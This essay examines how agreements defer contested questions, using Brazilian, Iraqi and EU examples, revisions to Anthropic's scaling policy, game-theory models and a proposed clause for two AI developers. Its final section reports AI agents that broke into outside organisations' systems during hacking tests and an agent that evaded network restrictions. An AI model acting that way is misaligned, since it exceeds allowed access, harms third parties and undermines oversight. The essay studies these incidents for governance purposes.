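Brazil's constitution has survived since 1988 while questions it deferred have stayed open. Its drafters also deferred one question successfully. They were divided over whether Brazil should have a presidential or a parliamentary government. Supporters of a presidency prevailed but agreed to let voters review the choice five years later. In 1993 Brazilians voted to keep the republic rather than become a monarchy, and to keep the presidency rather than move to a parliamentary system.

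This was a review clause, which settles a question provisionally and requires somebody to revisit it, so the hazard ratio for delegation clauses does not apply. Ginsburg and Dixon think the promise of a second vote made the first agreement possible, because the losers were conceding only five years. But they also suggest that the voters may have kept the presidency because established systems are hard to change or because people tend to prefer what they already have. In that case, the interim arrangement helped the presidency's supporters more than the losers had expected.

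The same drafters left many other subjects to later legislation. One observer calculated that Congress would have to pass 314 new laws and 56 complementary acts to put the constitution into effect. Brazil's electoral system then produced a Congress divided among many parties, and no party had won a majority by 2011. Many of the laws never passed. Presidents, courts and state governments settled some of the questions instead, though the drafters had not intended this.

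Part of the difference is that the plebiscite had a date, which the ordinary delegation clauses often lacked. Voters also had to answer just two questions once, and any turnout would produce an answer, whereas Congress had to assemble a majority hundreds of times and doing nothing was always easiest.

### A deadline in Iraq and none in South Africa

Iraq's 2005 constitution required a review committee to form at once and propose amendments within four months. Politicians took almost a year to form the committee, it missed its deadline, and its proposals were still stuck in parliament when Ginsburg and Dixon wrote in 2011. They conclude that a quick review can simply postpone the argument without giving the factions enough time to change their minds.

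The drafters left much of the scheme for sharing oil revenue to parliament, but they did not agree on what would happen in the meantime. Parliament had passed no national oil law by 2011, and the Kurdish region claimed the authority to pass its own. Deferring the question had made it more valuable to control the government that would decide it. Ginsburg and Dixon think this may be one reason Iraqi politicians needed nine months to form a government after the 2010 election.

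A review can also come too late. When Canada adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, the clause that lets legislatures override some of those rights was extremely controversial. By 2006 so many Canadians regarded it as part of the constitutional order that Paul Martin, the Liberal leader, found little support for preventing its use. Alder and Birch therefore need a date late enough for evaluators to learn something but early enough that neither company has built its business around the interim rule.

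South Africa's land clause had no deadline, which suited a question that parliament would have to answer more than once. The government, for example, later changed its land grants. The clause was partly vague, since it asked for "reasonable" measures, but it was clear who had to choose them.

Alder and Birch's question about a veto differs from land reform because a company with a finished model needs a yes or a no. The question of how evaluators should test for a particular danger is more like land reform, because a standing committee could keep revising the method without a final date.

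Australia's drafters avoided the Brazilian problem by providing an interim rule. The constitution's transitional arrangements for certain voting qualifications and procedures applied until the federal parliament passed its own laws. Parliament passed one law a year after federation and another only after seventeen years, and Ginsburg and Dixon say the difference had no practical consequence. A workable interim rule makes delay much less harmful, but it gives legislators less reason to hurry.

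### The EU's late standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 put a decider and a date into binding law. The Act imposes duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but describes many of them only in general terms. Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* that the EU left much of the detail to private standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. These bodies have technical knowledge that legislators lack, and they can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law. Legislators may also be glad to move sensitive questions away from public attention.

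The European Commission asked the two bodies in May 2023 to produce standards on ten subjects, including risk management and human oversight, by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and work continued towards 2026. The Act's duties for most high-risk systems would still begin on 2 August 2026. A company could comply without the standards, but it would have to work out for itself what the Act's general wording required, and a regulator might disagree.

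The work was difficult partly because standards that put terms such as discrimination and safety into practice are political as well as technical. Hennessy and Mügge report that the Commission acknowledged intervening in exceptional ways by joining working groups' discussions, especially about fundamental rights. If legislators cannot agree on what counts as an unfair decision, engineers will not necessarily find it easier. Such questions would slow any committee, though Hennessy and Mügge do not present them as a measured cause of the delay.

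One advantage of the original default was that companies, which supply many of the experts who write standards, could not postpone their legal duties by slowing the committee down. They could still ask legislators to postpone them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only when standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review, six days before most of the duties were due to begin. The law postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. A job applicant rejected by a biased program therefore has to wait another 16 months for the Act's main protections.

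The Act also let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver. That would have been slow too, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that forceful intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting. Even so, a backup decider is of limited use if the people who can appoint it would rather postpone the deadline.

Because the Act set a date, everyone could see that the standards were late, and the EU had to pass a law to excuse the delay. If the Act had told companies to comply "when appropriate", the delay would not have needed a vote. But the postponement also rewarded companies that had counted on it. A firm that was ready for August 2026 had paid for compliance 16 months earlier than a rival that waited, and may itself wait next time.

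### Anthropic's next safety level

Anthropic used a trigger instead of a date. Its first scaling policy, of September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The policy defined ASL-2, for the models Anthropic had then, and ASL-3, for the next degree of danger. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A trigger was sensible in principle, because nobody knew when a model would become that dangerous. The policy's default was to pause training if Anthropic's models outran its safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the levels "implicitly" required this pause.

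In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, as a precaution. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of releasing the model without keeping a promise it made in 2023. Anthropic replied that its current policy did contain ASL-4 capability thresholds, and that its tests had ruled out Opus 4 reaching them. Its critics answered that the 2023 promise also covered detailed tests to warn when a model was approaching those thresholds, and that these were missing.

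A threshold might be the ability to help a government's weapons programme, while a test would be a set of tasks and a score that shows a model is getting close to that ability. A company can write down the threshold without knowing how to design the test. Anthropic had kept part of its promise, and the argument was largely about how much the word "define" covered.

Critics also objected to how the promise had changed. They traced the change to version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, less than two months before the release. In its public log, Anthropic described that version as "minor updates" to clarify which capabilities would need stronger safeguards. Obsolete later added that Anthropic did discuss the change to the ASL-4 promise in a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page. Someone who read only the log could easily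 have missed it.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, version 2.2 also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, in what Anthropic again called a minor revision. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded sophisticated insiders in general. The change may have been reasonable, since stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is very hard. But because Anthropic made it so soon before having to meet the standard, it cannot expect outsiders to take its reasons on trust.

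Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, went much further and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to PC Gamer, the company argued that one developer achieves little by stopping while the others carry on. Anthropic moved the safety levels that had organised the earlier policy to an appendix of notes, where they remained in version 3.4, effective 8 July.

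The new policy replaced some of the old promises with public goals and reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that missing them would reflect poorly on it, but that they are not hard commitments. A journalist can check whether a report came out on time. But Anthropic can publish on time without deciding in advance how much risk would be too much, which was the purpose of defining the next level before reaching it.

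Someone involved in the change defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The writer points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text specifically warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself irrevocably. In a critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says he prefers Anthropic backing down openly to doing so silently, and especially to changing the policy just before a release. He also agrees that Anthropic has "stopped pretending" that it had red lines at which it would pause alone.

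Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic could revise its earlier promise, and this is the promise's main weakness as a deferral. Anthropic was the decider, judged whether a model had reached the trigger, and could rewrite the clause. Its board had to approve changes, in consultation with a trust the company had set up to protect its mission, but no rival or regulator could hold Anthropic to the original text. Alder and Birch are better placed because each can refuse to release the other from a joint deadline.

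The promise was still more useful than a vague promise to develop "appropriate" standards in good time. Because it named a level and an event, critics could identify what had changed, when, and which part Anthropic had not delivered.

### Rewriting the evaluator clause

Under Alder and Birch's delegation clause, a joint committee "shall decide by 1 March" on the evaluator's veto, and each company controls its own releases "until then". Constitution-makers usually use mandatory wording like "shall" too. Of 81 delegation clauses on voting qualifications that Ginsburg and Dixon examined, 58 required the legislature to act and 64 limited what it could decide. Haiti's 1950 constitution did both and added an interim rule that let women vote in municipal elections until the legislature passed a broader law.

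The rest of the companies' clause is less careful. A committee with equal numbers from each side can tie. "Until then" could mean until 1 March or until the committee decides, so on 2 March the companies might disagree about whether any rule applies. Nothing happens if the committee misses the date, and the same is true of the Seoul deadline and the White House accord's December dates. The committee's answer would also last indefinitely, even if the tests improved.

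An expiry date, or sunset clause, would deal with the last problem and might make the pledge easier to sign. For twenty years, the US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. Some historians think southern delegates accepted the time limit because they expected population growth in the southwest to increase their power, but the growth came in the northwest instead. An expiry date can win over both sides when each expects to be stronger later, although at least one of them is wrong. Ginsburg and Dixon add that when a clause expires, it can be unclear who has the power to make a new one, so the text should specify who does.

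A better version of the clause might read:

1. "A panel shall decide by 1 March whether, and for which dangers, an outside evaluator may block a release. Each company appoints one member, and the companies name a chair in this pledge. The panel decides by majority."
2. "If an evaluator objects to a release before the panel has decided, the panel shall decide within 14 days of the objection."
3. "If the panel misses either deadline, each company shall propose a rule within 7 days. The chair shall choose one of the two, unchanged, within 7 more."
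4. "Until there is a decision, each company decides on its own releases, but shall wait up to 28 days after an objection."
5. "The rule expires after 18 months. A panel shall decide on its replacement before then, by the same procedure."
6. "Only both companies together may change these terms, and they shall publish any change before it takes effect."

The clause combines a date with a trigger because Birch might finish a dangerous model in January. Its third sentence is meant to keep either company from gaining by delay. If Birch stalls, the chair chooses between two proposals, and would probably prefer a moderate one from Alder to Birch's flat refusal of any veto. Alder has the same reason not to demand a veto over everything. Arbitrators sometimes settle pay disputes this way, and the method works only if both sides think the chair is fair.

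The 28-day wait would protect outsiders a little while the question is open. But competitors would be agreeing to delay releases, so they would need an antitrust lawyer's advice before signing.

Parties may also be less willing to sign a clause that is sure to produce an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the incident reports are worth 10 to Birch and that Birch thinks the chair is equally likely to choose a veto or reject one. If Birch would lose 8 from a veto, its average loss from the clause is 4, so it still gains 6 on average by signing. If it would lose 24, the average loss is 12, and Birch would rather have no pledge. Alder could then get the incident reports only by accepting a clause that might never produce an answer.

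## When does a deferral hold, and when does it break down?

If Alder signs a clause that may never settle the disputed standard, no committee will stop Birch from acting as if its own reading had been accepted. Birch may still hold back because it wants to keep receiving incident reports. Its choice depends on how much it would gain by acting now and how much it would lose later.

### The price of imposing a reading

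Suppose that the companies signed the ambiguous clause, under which a release is "subject to review", and an evaluator objects to Birch's next model. Birch can delay the release without conceding that it has to, or it can impose its own reading by going ahead. Let g be what it gains by going ahead. Alder then ends all cooperation, which was worth v to Birch in every period, say every quarter. Let δ be the weight that Birch gives the next period compared with the present one. Its later losses are δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which add up to δv/(1 − δ), so Birch holds back if:

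g ≤ δv / (1 − δ)

With invented values of g = 6 and v = 1, δ must be at least 0.857. If δ is 0.9, the later losses total 9 and Birch holds back.

Now suppose each period also brings a 10 per cent chance that one company takes a decisive lead and the relationship ends. Birch benefits from cooperation in the next period only if the relationship survives, so the effective δ falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The later losses shrink to about 4.3, and Birch releases the model. With these figures, the deferral fails once the chance of a decisive lead reaches about 5 per cent per period.

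The condition assumes that Alder notices at once and stops cooperating for good. If Alder stopped for only a year, Birch would lose just 3.1 and would not hold back. The condition also assumes that nobody knows of a final period, since Birch would have nothing to lose by imposing its reading in the last one. Finally, it assumes that releasing the model does not itself help Birch take the lead, because that would make g larger than 6.

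States face a more extreme version of the problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. They point out that states usually hold one another to promises through repeated dealings, which works only if a wronged state can respond later. A state could promise restraint and then break its word once its lead left the others unable to respond.

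Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive lead is technically possible, and they think rivals might expect it to be temporary. A temporary lead would interrupt cooperation without ending it, so the leader would still have something to lose by breaking a promise. But the condition depends on what the parties believe, so the deferral can fail if both expect a decisive lead, even if nobody could achieve one.

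A deferral can break down for reasons other than the chance of a decisive lead. Each row below changes one feature of the original example, where δ = 0.9, and keeps the others the same.

| What changes | Gain from imposing a reading | Later losses | Does the company hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Each period has a 10% chance of a decisive lead | 6 | 4.3 | No |
| The other side stops cooperating only after five periods, because it is slow to notice | 6 | 5.9 | No, but only just |
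| The default costs the company 0.4 per period | 6 | 5.4 | No |
| A newcomer halves the value of cooperation | 6 | 4.5 | No |
| An audience at home raises the gain | 10 | 9.0 | No |

The example starts close to the limit, so modest changes can alter the outcome. If the gain were only 2, every loss in the table would be large enough to make the company hold back.

### How flexible terms breed grievance

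In the formula, Alder either cooperates fully or stops. In practice, it could keep cooperating but do it badly. Birch might release its model over the objection and still receive incident reports, but the reports might arrive late and leave out anything useful.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested whether flexible terms provoke this kind of behaviour. Their participants were students in Zurich, who played as buyers and sellers for 15 rounds, in groups of two buyers and two sellers that changed every round. Each round had four steps:

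1. A buyer chose a rigid contract, which fixed the price in advance, or a flexible one, which fixed only a minimum. Under a flexible contract the buyer would later choose any price from the minimum up to 140.
2. An auction offered the contract to both sellers at a slowly rising price, and the first to accept won it.
3. The seller's cost became known. It had an 80 per cent chance of being 20 and a 20 per cent chance of being 80. Rigid prices were too low to cover the high cost, so under a rigid contract the two then did not trade and received 10 each.
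4. If they traded, the seller chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 extra and reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100.

Buyers chose the flexible contract, which allowed them to trade at either cost, only half the time, and on average it earned them less. If sellers cared only about money, buyers should have always chosen it, because such sellers would never pay 5 to spoil the product.

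| Result | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 41 | 51 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyers' average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Sellers' average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers spoiled the product more often under the flexible contract, even though buyers paid them more. Fehr and colleagues explain this with a theory by Hart and John Moore, in which a contract shapes what people feel entitled to. Sellers who accepted a fixed price of 41 get what they expected, while those whose contract allows any price up to 140 may hope for much more than 51 and resent the buyer for not paying it.

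The researchers then lowered the maximum price from 140 to 95. Buyers paid less, yet the share of normal-quality products rose from 75 to 81 per cent when the cost was low. When the cost was high, 95 was the only possible price, and the share rose from 70 to 95 per cent. Sellers seem to have minded a low price less when the contract gave them less reason to hope for a high one. But 27 of the 68 sellers in the main experiment never spoiled a product, and another 24 did so only under flexible contracts.

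Birch is in roughly the buyer's position when it decides how to apply a loose clause, and Alder is in the seller's when it decides how carefully to write its reports. The phrase "appropriate weight" lets Alder hope for something close to a veto, so Alder may resent a release that a precise clause would have clearly allowed.

But these sellers, unlike AI developers, had competed for their contracts, which seems to have made even a low fixed price feel legitimate. When a random draw set the terms instead, normal quality under rigid contracts fell to 84 per cent, against 78 per cent under flexible ones, narrowing the gap from 19 percentage points to 6. A companion study, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, also found that terms set without competition no longer served as a reference point. Alder cannot auction its pledge to a dozen companies like Birch, so a precise clause might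 cause almost as much resentment as a loose one, especially if one company felt that the other had forced it to sign.

The students also could not talk to each other, and they dealt with a different partner almost every round. Only the sellers could retaliate, and nobody disputed what a contract meant. In a similar experiment, Brandts, Ellman and Charness (2016, *Let's Talk*) found that free communication reversed the advantage of rigid contracts, so that flexible ones earned much more. The executives of Alder and Birch can telephone each other, but they must protect secrets and satisfy their antitrust lawyers, so talking may help them less.

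Flexibility is also worth more when circumstances change often. If the high cost had arisen in about half the rounds and everyone had behaved as before, the average profits at each cost imply that buyers would have earned more from flexible contracts. Circumstances in AI may well change that often. But *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2015) found that parties sometimes did better by writing a simple rigid contract and revising it later than by building in flexibility from the start. For Alder and Birch, this suggests agreeing on a narrow veto now and planning to revise it.

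### How soon does the question come up?

An undecided clause causes little trouble until a release is in dispute, and some disputes matter much more than others. With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, Birch would delay any release worth less than 9 to it. It might therefore delay ten minor releases worth 2 each, then refuse to delay its most important model, worth 12. After the first ten disputes, Alder could easily believe that the companies had reached an understanding, when Birch had agreed to the delays only because the stakes were low.

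The companies also need time to learn about evaluators before a serious dispute arises. At the earlier rate of one serious objection per 20 releases, Birch has a 66 per cent chance of going two years without one if it makes four releases a year, and a 44 per cent chance if it makes eight. A committee that takes two years to decide on a rule may well face a serious objection before then.

### Can each side see what the other does?

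Alder can easily see whether Birch has released a model, but would find it much harder to see how Birch trains one or uses it internally. An undecided rule about training therefore gives Birch more opportunity to follow its own reading unnoticed than an undecided rule about release. As in Fearon's model of enforcement, cheating is more attractive when the other side is slow to detect it.

Rivals also have trouble seeing who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two states may therefore judge the balance of power differently. Suppose that Alder puts the chance of a decisive lead at 2 per cent per period and Birch puts it at 10. Alder calculates that Birch would lose 7.5 by imposing its reading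 and expects it to hold back. Birch estimates the loss at only 4.3, so it goes ahead.

Better monitoring could reduce such mistakes if both sides trusted the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip and produce verifiable records of how the chip had been used. A state that did not design the device would worry about hidden weaknesses. One solution would be to install two processors, one made by each side, and lock the chip if their outputs differed.

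Inspectors would also take apart a small sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. They would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one compromised device if a state had tampered with a batch of 1,000, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it had tampered with one. A state would need many chips to train a forbidden model in secret, but Aarne and Petrie warn that it might need to compromise only one to extract a powerful model from the system. Random inspection would therefore be more useful for an agreement about large training runs than for one about securing model weights, although the proposal also includes other safeguards.

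### Can both sides live with the default?

The Taiwan arrangement lasted partly because all three governments could accept the default. But a default can become harder to accept when the parties' positions change. Alder may not mind letting each company decide on its own releases while its models are the best on the market. If Birch overtakes it, Alder loses customers to models it thinks an evaluator should have blocked.

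Birch could compensate Alder for this without settling the question. In the table, a default that takes 0.4 per period from a company reduces the value of cooperation from 1 to 0.6. If Birch sent more detailed incident reports worth an extra 0.2 to Alder, that value would rise to 0.8, and Alder would lose 7.2 by ending the arrangement and gain only 6. Birch would have to accept the small burden of sending these reports for as long as it wanted the question left open.

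### Newcomers and successors

Now suppose a third developer, Cedar, starts releasing models that no outsider has evaluated. Alder and Birch lose customers to Cedar whenever they delay a release, and their reports to each other don't cover Cedar's incidents. Both may conclude that the pledge is no longer worth keeping, although neither has broken it.

Inviting Cedar to sign would help, but it could also disturb the arrangement. Alder and Birch spent weeks arguing about the evaluator's role, so they know they left it open. Cedar's lawyers have only the text, and could sincerely tell a reporter that it obviously gives evaluators a veto. A founding company would then have to contradict them in public or appear to agree. If Alder and Birch state in the pledge that they have not settled the point, later signatories will know it too.

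New leaders can cause the same difficulty inside an existing party. The House gag rule ended mainly because elections replaced the members who had supported it. Patell and Guest make a similar point about promises between states, whose intentions can change because new people take office or because the same people want different things once they have more power. A chief executive who informally assures a rival that the company will not press its reading cannot promise much about what the next chief executive will do.

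### What do audiences at home demand?

An ambiguous text is easiest to keep when leaders can give their own supporters different accounts of it and nobody compares them. Alder's chief executive might tell the company's safety staff that evaluators now have real power, while Birch's tells investors that Birch still controls its releases. If a journalist prints both statements together, Alder's staff may demand that the company enforce its reading. Alder's executive then has a new reason to force the issue, which is to keep the staff. Trimble was in a similar position when unionist voters expected the IRA to disarm immediately.

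Governments sometimes use public promises to make themselves more trustworthy, because a leader who breaks one may lose support at home. Patell and Guest doubt that this would work well with a foreign adversary. American voters might not punish a president for breaking such a promise, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. If the promise is ambiguous, voters may even discourage a leader from compromising, since those who have heard only their own government's reading will regard any concession to the other side as the real breach.

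A deferral is easier to keep when newspapers and voters pay little attention to the subject. Few people outside the companies would care how Alder formats its incident reports, so the two sides could leave that open for years. The evaluator's veto would be harder to leave open because it affects jobs, profits and public safety, and both sides' supporters will want to know who won.

### When does delay only postpone the conflict?

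Courts also put off decisions, sometimes to avoid a confrontation they might lose. Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, examine constitutional courts that delay the practical effect of their rulings. A court may declare a law invalid but leave it in force temporarily, apply a new rule only in future, or require the government to comply in stages. It may also decide the case before it narrowly while stating broad principles for later ones. Dixon and Issacharoff find these strategies in some of the most successful systems of constitutional review, including those of Germany, India, Colombia and Indonesia.

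In most of these examples, the court has already answered the question and delayed only the effect of its answer. Alder and Birch could do the same by agreeing now that, from next January, an evaluator may block a release for the gravest dangers. Birch would have time to prepare, and Alder would know the rule was coming. But Birch could release its most dangerous model in December, so the companies would still need an interim limit.

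Other courts avoid the question itself. *Analyzing Avoidance* (Delaney, 2016) describes the usual justification, that legislators may resolve the dispute during the delay or the public may come to agree about it. *Why Do Courts Delay?* (Beim, Clark and Patty, 2017) models a less obvious reason, in which a judge knows the right answer to an easy question but puts it off because answering it would raise a harder one. Once Alder and Birch agree that an evaluator may block a release, they have to decide who counts as an evaluator and how much of the model that person may see, so they might prefer to leave the first question open even if they privately agree on the answer.

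Dixon and Issacharoff also discuss the risk that delay only postpones an inevitable conflict. Alder and Birch can partly judge this risk before they sign by asking each other what would change their minds. If Birch opposes a veto because evaluators raise too many false alarms, a year of better tests might bring the companies closer. If Birch would reject a veto even from a perfect evaluator, because it thinks a company should control its own products, no test result will change its mind. Waiting would then be useful only if it changed the companies' bargaining power or made a quarrel less harmful.

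A court can also gain support while it waits. When Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, tried to remove the chief justice in 2007, mass demonstrations by lawyers helped get the judge reappointed. Dixon and Issacharoff argue that governments find it difficult to ignore rulings that most lawyers support. Like a court, a panel appointed by Alder and Birch would have no police to enforce its decisions. Birch would find it harder to ignore a decision in the evaluators' favour if they had earned the respect of engineers and journalists during the delay.

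### AI agents that left their tests

A deferral can face a forcing event even when neither side has tried to impose its reading. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability when hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR described the agents' conduct the next month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests with faulty settings, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth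 hacking incident.

These incidents exposed a gap between rules about releasing models and rules about testing them. An evaluator's veto like the one Alder wants would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during the tests, when nobody was asking for permission to release them. The Seoul commitments cover development, but they leave each company to decide which risks are intolerable. Evaluators need to test dangerous abilities, so a standard also has to cover how securely they run the tests.

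They also raised the question of who must report an incident, to whom and how soon. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest tests involved. Even with Alder and Birch's undisputed promise to report "every serious incident", the two companies could disagree about whether to count the days from the break-in or from when the reporting company discovered it. The promise also covers only reports to the other company, not to the victim.

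The third unsettled standard was when a company must stop work. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted external hacking tests. Each company chose for itself what to stop and when to restart, and neither had to show that it had met a condition the other accepted.

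Other responses came in September. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on the 9th, Amodei published his proposals for pacing AI on the 12th, and six companies signed the White House accord on the 29th. The break-ins may have caused the pauses, the pauses may have caused the calls for rules, and those calls may have produced the accord, but the order of events alone does not establish this.

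The Hugging Face attack may not have been the only cause of these actions. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies became public at the end of September, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. OpenAI's August pause had another possible cause, since the company had said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its next model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Amodei was also concerned that AI systems were beginning to improve themselves, and the accord's signatories had an election approaching.

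News agencies disagreed about what prompted a second OpenAI pause in late September. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to an agent that evaded network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

The break-ins probably made action more urgent, and the companies' own pauses are the responses most closely tied to them. But the companies dealt with the incidents separately, and then signed an accord that, like earlier texts, left the common rule for later. The accord did not settle most of the questions the incidents had raised. It calls for controls to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways, but it sets no time limit for telling a victim and no condition that requires a company to stop training. The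 US-China incident channel was also not operating by mid-November.
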